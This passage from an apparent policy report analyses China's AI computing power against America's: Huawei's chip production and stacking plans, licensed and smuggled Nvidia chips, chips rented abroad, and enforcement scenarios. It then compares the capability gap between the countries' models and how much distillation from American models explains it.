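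An AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. A phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds, so the heat between an Ascend's layers is difficult to remove. Stacking also increases losses from defects, because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of phone-chip pairs would work, but under 2% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre chips would. Those figures assume the factory pairs chips without testing them first. It could avoid much of the loss by testing each chip and bonding only those that work.

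The machines for stacking chips are mostly outside the American export controls. The Dutch company Besi leads the market for machines that bond tested chips, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. But Washington restricts some of the machines that Huawei would need for high yields or for more than two layers. The controls may therefore do little to stop Huawei from making its first stacked Ascends, though they may make it harder to produce them cheaply in large numbers.

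Nvidia is expected to stack circuits too, in Feynman, a chip due in 2028 that would use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Feynman would have over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, nearly four times as many as Huawei's 2028 Ascend chip. LogicFolding could let Huawei keep improving its chips in the 2030s without EUV, but it probably won't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia unless Nvidia slows down.

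### Electricity can't replace missing chips

McGuire's December 2025 article *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation and everything else AI needs except computing power. Plentiful electricity lets Chinese companies use inefficient chips, but for now they have too few chips to use much of that electricity.

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite pictures, that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. Epoch expects it to hold 141,000 by early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) puts Horinger at about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore hold over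 a million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, and Epoch's projections imply about 3.6 for a building with Ascend 950s that is due to open in February 2028. At those rates, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only 2 to 3 gigawatts. China could supply far more, but the extra power wouldn't help until Huawei makes more chips. In Epoch's generous scenario for 2030, a single year's output would need 25 gigawatts or more unless the chips become more efficient. An American company might struggle to find that much power, so China's advantage in electricity could begin to matter around then.

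### Why forecasts of Chinese output differ

McGuire compared Huawei's and Nvidia's roadmaps and assumed how many chips each company would make. In his middle case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and its computing power is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. His high case doubles the number of chips and gives 4% and 2%, the percentages Anthropic cites. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between the two cases. This agreement is reassuring, but both forecasts rely on the same roadmaps and will be wrong in the same direction if Nvidia's next chips are late or Huawei's are better than planned.

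*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If all of that capacity went to Ascends and every processor had memory, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. But the report expects CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks of HBM that year, and each 910C needs eight, so that is enough for 250,000 to 300,000. A forecast based on SMIC's wafers alone would suggest that China is about to catch up, but memory is scarcer and so limits how much computing power China can produce.

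That could change as memory becomes easier to get. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. They don't compare it with memory, so their claim is compatible with Epoch's view. But chips like the 950PR need SMIC's wafers and no HBM, so SMIC's capacity will become the limit sooner if Chinese companies make more of them. Epoch acknowledges that its figures would be too high if processors or packaging ran short first.

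The most optimistic forecast, from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is that China will meet 66% of its own demand for advanced chips by 2035 (Li, 2026, *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*). According to Caixin's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026), Goldman expects Chinese demand for wafers at 7 nanometres and below to grow by 17% a year to 619,000 a month in 2035, with supply falling 34% short.

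Goldman's 66% and Epoch's 1% can both be right because Goldman compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, while Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia. Goldman's figure is also for a date seven years later. And Goldman counts wafers, so a wafer of phone chips counts as much as a wafer of AI chips, and a 7-nanometre wafer counts as much as a more advanced one.

| Forecast | What it measures | Result |
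|---|---|---|
| McGuire, middle case | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | The same | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | The same | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | The same | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, generous scenario | Huawei's compute in 2030 as a share of Nvidia's in 2028 | 12 to 18% |
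| Goldman Sachs | Chinese wafers at 7 nm and below as a share of Chinese demand | 66% in 2035 |

Goldman's forecast is ambitious but believable. Meeting 66% of demand in 2035 would take about 410,000 wafers a month. Chinese capacity would have to grow by about 25% a year from SMIC's 45,000 at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to grow by a third a year until 2027. But this growth requires many more lithography machines. If the MATCH Act stops ASML from selling them, China will have to rely on its existing machines and on a domestic industry that planned to make five a year. In *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*, Yu (2026) thinks China could catch up in chips first. This is most likely if China can keep importing lithography machines.

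Chinese factories are therefore very unlikely to end US chip denial by 2028, and could threaten it by 2030 only if nearly everything went right. The forecasts are much less reassuring for Washington if AI becomes decisive only in 2040, because China may have had EUV machines for several years by then, and even Goldman's forecast stops in 2035.

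## How much American computing power China gets despite the controls

China makes so few AI chips that most of its compute still comes from American ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all the AI chips Chinese companies own or can rent added up to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, more than an eighth of the world's AI compute.

| How China gets the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
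|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

American designs make up about two-thirds of the total. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is limited support for that figure because it depends on the article's assumption that only a fifth of China's computing capacity is in use on average. Training and running the models takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, so if two-fifths of capacity were in use, the estimate would fall to 1.4 million.

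Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's compute at 9%, excluding rented chips. But ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch, so the two were likely to agree.

### Licensed sales

Most of China's legal American chips are H20s. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of them, but they calculate so slowly that together they have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s.

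The H200 should have changed this. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each company can buy up to 100,000 chips according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, or 75,000 according to Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). The licences could therefore cover a total of 750,000 to 1 million chips.

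Very few H200s have arrived in China. Sales of them there were under 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July. In the next quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who ran the company between Huang's resignation and his return, didn't say why. Sales over the two quarters total at most $3.3 billion. At $25,000 a chip, roughly what H100s cost in several smuggling cases, that is about 130,000 chips. The number running in China may be lower, since the reported deliveries are about 10,000 chips each to several internet companies.

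The main obstacle has been Beijing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, because 600,000 chips would cost about $15 billion. Either Nvidia hasn't recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high. Chinese companies can't use the chips in Hong Kong because the city lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

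An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. If the report is right, Beijing could therefore increase the compute inside China by about a third whenever it chose, and Washington might struggle to stop chips that have already reached Hong Kong.

### Smuggled chips

In a typical case of diversion, a company in Malaysia or Singapore orders servers and tells the seller it will use them there. It then passes them to a broker, who sends them to China. Selling restricted chips is not a crime inside China, so dealers there can advertise. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 of these dealers.

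Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nine-tenths of that comes from the Megaspeed case and one in which the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Epoch lowers the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It guesses that journalists and officials have detected 25% of the smuggling (with a range of 10% to 80%). The result is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

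Epoch's other method estimates smuggling from dealers' sales. It assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers each sold between 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024, and makes similar assumptions for 2025. This gives about 700,000. Combining the methods, Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's range. Epoch based its detection rate partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are caught, and smuggled chips may be easier or harder to spot. Epoch gave more weight to the method with the lower result, but the combined estimate is closer to the higher one because, it explains, averaging two lopsided distributions raises the median and narrows the range.

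Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk built its estimate on that figure, and Epoch borrowed much of the method. A single discovery can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 chips when the Supermicro case became public.

Small purchases can matter too. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers bundled them into much larger contracts. These chips add nothing noticeable to China's total computing power, but most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, which can do useful work with very few chips.

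### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks far more has got through. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and newer chips do more work per kilowatt. The claim therefore amounts to somewhere between one and two million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch's estimate of 660,000 a year earlier.

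Trade statistics provide public evidence that servers restricted by American law reach China through other countries. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to China through Malaysia, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide the servers from their own customs officers, because the trade breaks American law rather than Chinese law.

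But a legal server that passed through a Malaysian warehouse would create the same mismatch. Trade statistics seldom match anyway, and the customs category includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and the average jumped in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, which means many of these must contain AI chips. From such figures, they conclude that at least $11 billion of AI servers reached China in 2026.

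This is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, though their description of the public statistics as "infallible" is too strong. Licensed H200s are also made in Taiwan, so China would record them the same way. But they travel through the United States, so they can't explain the high prices on the route through Malaysia.

The trade figures also fall far short of 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would use less than half a gigawatt. The rest of the claim depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States. If so, Epoch's customs data would count some chips now in China as being in the United States.

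Epoch compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips, so it is hard to doubt that smuggling runs to billions of dollars. It is still unclear whether the total is closer to half a million H100-equivalents or two million.

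### How Megaspeed got its chips

In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred sales of advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. Three weeks later a holding company belonging to the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed, which it owned, to a new company in Singapore. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. McGuire, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, notes that Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres. It finished the year with $5.7 million in cash.

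Alibaba agreed to be Megaspeed's main customer, and lenders provided billions of dollars, which Megaspeed used to buy Nvidia chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to have been Blackwells, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China.

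Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. The list didn't bind Nvidia's customers, and some of them kept supplying Megaspeed. The Commerce Department paused its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel got in touch, according to reports that Rhodium Group cites. Officials also delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months.

The department finally acted on 23 November 2026, after the scandal had broken. It put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the stated reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, which is a suspicion rather than a finding. Megaspeed says that it did "lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August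 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Jensen Huang told senators in December that he hadn't known Megaspeed was diverting chips. Even if that is true, the screening was poor. The rules depended on where a buyer had its headquarters, so moving ownership to Singapore satisfied them. A seller who asked how a company with $5.7 million could order billions of dollars of chips would have learned much more.

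Alibaba could legally rent the chips that didn't go missing, so even perfect enforcement against smuggling might have left Chinese customers using more than half of what Megaspeed bought.

### Chips from foreign factories

Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend processors, according to congressional testimony reported by The Cipher Brief. Each Ascend 910C needs two, so 2 million would be enough for a million chips, or about 770,000 H100-equivalents. This deception alone may have given China more computing power than all the smuggled Nvidia chips in Epoch's central estimate.

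It also means that the row for Chinese designs in ChinaTalk's count doesn't measure what Chinese factories can do. The count includes 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one piece each, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two. Together they need 1.9 million pieces, almost exactly the number TSMC made. SMIC made some of the pieces in these chips, and Huawei may not have used all of TSMC's, but a large share of the computing power in that row probably came from Taiwan.

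The stock will run out, and Huawei will find it harder to get more the same way. McGuire says the November rule restored checks on foundry customers that the Biden administration had introduced but officials had not fully enforced.

### Renting chips abroad

Before the November rule, Chinese companies could generally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Carnegie Endowment describes a deal in which Tencent rented 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion, or $80,000 a chip, including the building and electricity. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years.

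King estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. For the top figure, King starts with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves 16 million, and subtracting the chips that America's leading AI laboratories use leaves 11 million. Removing other chips that are not for rent leaves about 9 million. China would reach that figure only by renting every available chip in the world, so it is an upper limit and gives almost no indication of how much China is likely to rent.

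The bottom figure is the sum of the deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks it is close to the truth. ChinaTalk's estimate is about a million because it includes an allowance for unreported deals.

Both may already be too low. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, thought the largest data centre ByteDance shares with the American cloud company Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. A B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the site would hold around 625,000 H100-equivalents.

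Chinese laboratories can probably train large models on chips rented abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie. ChinaTalk doubts that this can work, arguing that data takes too long to travel from China, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, and they can all be in the same building. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad are likely to be a bigger nuisance than the delay.

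The November rule has already disrupted this business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have paused loans, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But they add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. The Remote Access Security Act may leave gaps too. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS considers the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow.

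### A forecast for 2026

Grunewald forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, not counting rented chips. The 90% range was 150,000 to 600,000, or 375,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Licensed H200s would supply about 60% of the total and Huawei about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascend chips made abroad through proxies.

| Channel | Forecast, in H100-equivalents | Later evidence |
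|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | At most about 130,000 by late October |
| Huawei's Chinese-made chips | 200,000 | 880,000 for all Ascends (Epoch AI) |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | About 550,000 if $11 billion of Blackwell servers got in |

The forecast for licensed sales was much too high because China refused chips that the US government had approved for sale. The forecast would have been too low if the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong had entered mainland China.

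The figure for Huawei looks much too low, although forecasters disagree. David Feith's range, equivalent to 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, agrees with Grunewald's estimate. The disagreement may be partly because over two-fifths of Epoch's total is the new Ascend with slower memory. Trade figures suggest that smuggling brought in several times what Grunewald expected, and more than licensed sales did. So most of the American chips that reached China in 2026 were probably smuggled, even though Washington was willing to sell China nearly a million that year.

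### Could chips report their own location?

James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that technology to verify a chip's location could cut smuggling to "negligible levels", and that Nvidia has reportedly built it. The Chip Security Act is meant to require similar technology.

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a server in a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, which is closer than any part of mainland China. A smuggler could not make the chip seem closer than it is, because the reply can only be delayed.

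Such checks would have exposed Megaspeed's missing chips in days instead of years. They would be less effective against chips already in China, whose owners can disconnect them, and someone would still have to investigate when a chip stopped responding. "Negligible" is optimistic given how Commerce handled the warnings it had. The checks also wouldn't flag rented chips, since those are where their owners say they are.

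### What enforcement could change

Rhodium Group combines all these channels in two scenarios. One assumes strict enforcement, and the other assumes a transactional policy of renting computing power to China through American cloud companies. The American advantage in 2030 depends on both American policy and China's chip factories.

| Chinese chip production | Strict enforcement | Transactional policy |
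|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 17 times | 5 times |
| Grows fast | 5 times | 3 times |

If Chinese production grows slowly, strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage. If it grows fast, enforcement raises the advantage by only two-thirds.

The same figures can be expressed as Chinese compute per 100 units of American compute. With slow production, China has 6 units under strict enforcement and 20 under the transactional policy. With fast production, it has 20 and 33. Strict enforcement removes 13 or 14 units either way, but that is a smaller share of China's compute when production is fast, because China has more of its own chips. Enforcement is therefore worth much more under slow production if the goal is to keep America many times ahead, but about the same in both cases if the goal is to limit how much China can do in total.

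In 2027, the United States has 12 times as much computing power as China under strict enforcement and 7 times as much under the transactional policy. Strict enforcement therefore leaves China with about two-fifths less computing power than the transactional policy within a year, before Chinese factories can make up the loss.

Rhodium expects something between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and advisers keep gaining and losing influence over Trump. But both policies require Washington to first stop the smuggling and unregulated renting of American chips. A president who wants to trade access to those chips has little to offer if Chinese companies can get them through Malaysia. If those routes stay open, China could get more American computing power than under either policy.

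## Whether more computing power keeps American models ahead

The United States has had several times as much AI compute as China for years, and its models have stayed ahead, but never by much. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that the best Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The argument for tighter chip controls depends on compute producing a bigger lead in future, and opponents can point out that it has produced only a small one so far.

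### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), both measure the gap in months. They estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty from test results, as one might for students and exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The estimates are the values that best fit all the results, and the gap is roughly the time since an American model first had the Chinese model's ability.

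In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the best models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public, so DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for them. In one of them, a model has to rewrite software tools in another programming language. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. According to DeepSeek's technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, V4 trails the best models "by approximately 3 to 6 months".

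The gap looked much smaller on leaderboards. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It came third on a widely used index, three points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

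The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated that Kimi K3 lagged the US frontier by about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months on Epoch AI's, which covers a wider range of abilities and weights hard tests properly. Results on hacking support the longer figure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. But Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that the gap in hacking had narrowed, with leading open models 4 to 7 months behind in 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

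In the autumn, measures of the gap moved in opposite directions within weeks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in early October that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at a record low of about 3%. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced many of the tests in its index, so that private questions or hidden answers accounted for 60% of the score. The best open model trailed the leader by three points on the old tests and by 12 on the new ones. By early December the gap was 18 points, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026).

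| Date (2026) | Measure | Chinese gap |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| July | Artificial Analysis, old tests, Kimi K3 | 3 points, or 1.5 months |
| July | Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 | About 5 months |
| Early October | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3% |
| Late October | Artificial Analysis, new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 points |
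| Early December | Artificial Analysis, new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18 points |

The jump from 3 to 12 points came from the change of tests, so it doesn't show what happened in October. It does suggest that the old tests had overstated Chinese models' performance all year. The rise from 12 to 18 is better evidence of a widening gap, because the tests stayed nearly the same while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released stronger models. The gap could still shrink when Chinese companies release their next ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November, which would be longer than usual but well short of the record.

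The new tests don't all favour American companies. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7% on a private coding test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's work. Over the whole index, though, the DeepSeek model scored 32 points and the leader 58.

### Why a percentage and a lag in months can disagree

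On an easy test, even a much better model can't score much higher. In CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every 200 points triples the odds of completing a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as good. When DeepSeek's model has a 97% chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 has a 99.8% chance, but when DeepSeek's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's is 93%. A leaderboard full of easy tasks will show a gap of only a few percentage points between models that are many months apart.

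A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. CAISI rates GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which is 37% lower. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would shrink the gap to 20% without changing what they predict, because only the difference between them is meaningful.

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but there are two ways to count it. The usual way is to count back to when American companies had a model as good as China's best is now. How long China will take to build a model as good as America's current best matters more for policy. The two figures can differ a lot when American progress speeds up. From January to May 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, were four months, or 8 points, behind on Epoch AI's index. So American companies had gained those 8 points in about four months. Moonshot has been gaining about 14 points a year by scaling01's estimate,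 and at that rate it would need seven months to gain the same 8 points.

Chinese models can fall further behind in ability without falling further behind in time. At Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 points a year for the frontier, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. If American and Chinese models both improved twice as fast, the lag would still be seven months, but the gap would be about 16 points.

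All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 thinks American companies were holding back their strongest models when Kimi K3 came out. The gap between American and Chinese laboratories is therefore probably larger than the gap between their public models, unless Chinese companies hold back their models for as long.

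### Getting more from fewer chips

A developer that is behind can make up for having fewer chips with better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, released three months earlier. Kimi scored 145 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference of about four months at the frontier's usual rate of progress. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and neither figure includes the experiments before the final training run. Still, only a very large error in the estimate would make ability look proportional to computation.

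One of the main techniques is to build a model from many specialised parts and use only a few of them at a time. The computation needed to train a model is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token. If it used them all, training it would take 27 times as much computation.

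A follower also wastes less on ideas that don't work, because it can see from the leader's products which abilities are worth pursuing. But American companies can read the same papers and apply the same efficient methods on more hardware. 祁 notes that some OpenAI and Google models now compete with Chinese ones on cost as well as ability. Better algorithms therefore help explain how China has kept up with less computing power, but they are a weaker explanation of how it could overtake the United States.

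### How much distillation explains

Distillation lets a follower benefit from a training run that another company paid for. A Chinese laboratory can train its model on answers from Claude or GPT, and it can also have Claude or GPT grade its own model's answers. According to 祁, the most valuable material is now the record of a long task in which a strong model reads a codebase, finds the bug, tries a fix and corrects itself when the fix fails.

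In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. In September it reported a larger campaign. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The companies have not publicly confirmed all the details.

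The Chinese defence is that distillation is common practice. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a "widely accepted industry technique" and objects to American companies describing it as theft. Chinese officials made a similar argument in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Arguing that distillation is legitimate also doesn't address how much China depends on it.

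An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If each exchange in the February case averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 80 billion. The food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 35 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace ordinary training, but it could matter a great deal in the later stages, when a model learns to do long tasks, because ordinary text seldom records how people do them.

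Test scores are only weak evidence of distillation. Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, which scaling01 thinks could be a sign of distillation. The cause could equally be that catching up is easier than leading, or that companies trained for well-known tests. The Decoder sees Kimi K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusations. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. But a company that cared more about coding than hacking would get the same results.

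### What Chinese laboratories say about their chips

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who complained about the chip bans in 2024, discussed them again in July 2026, when he spent about four hours answering investors' questions in private. A transcript soon circulated online, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines how much of it is credible. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused a further round of fundraising and that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public. Bloomberg's account is good evidence that the meeting happened and that something leaked, but it doesn't confirm the transcript's wording.

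In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. That would be roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so this isn't its whole supply. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users, but estimates that for training a leading model, one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascends.

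Other Chinese experts say in public that chips are a weakness, though few blame chips alone. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still had to catch up in high-end chips, in basic AI architecture and in the technology around them. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government telecoms research institute, complained that Chinese chips use different software systems, so developers spend time adapting their models to each. The consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers can't solve the problem with domestic chips because "they can't get the volume".

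Chinese startups probably suffer most. Brookings points out that they are short of capital as well as chips, whereas Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if Washington lifted every control.

### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that the company had used some of them in training, but it is unclear for which part. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is by far the most demanding part because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and one faulty machine can delay the rest. In later stages, separate copies of the model can do much of the work independently. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips could handle much of this later work, but finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them. eyeonchina,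 in *Where Are They Now*, goes too far in calling V4 a documented move to "a fully domestic Chinese stack".

Meituan has a stronger claim. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to go back to an earlier saved version. Cunningham considers this technically feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, but outsiders can't verify how smoothly the run went. The model performs well below the frontier, at around the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

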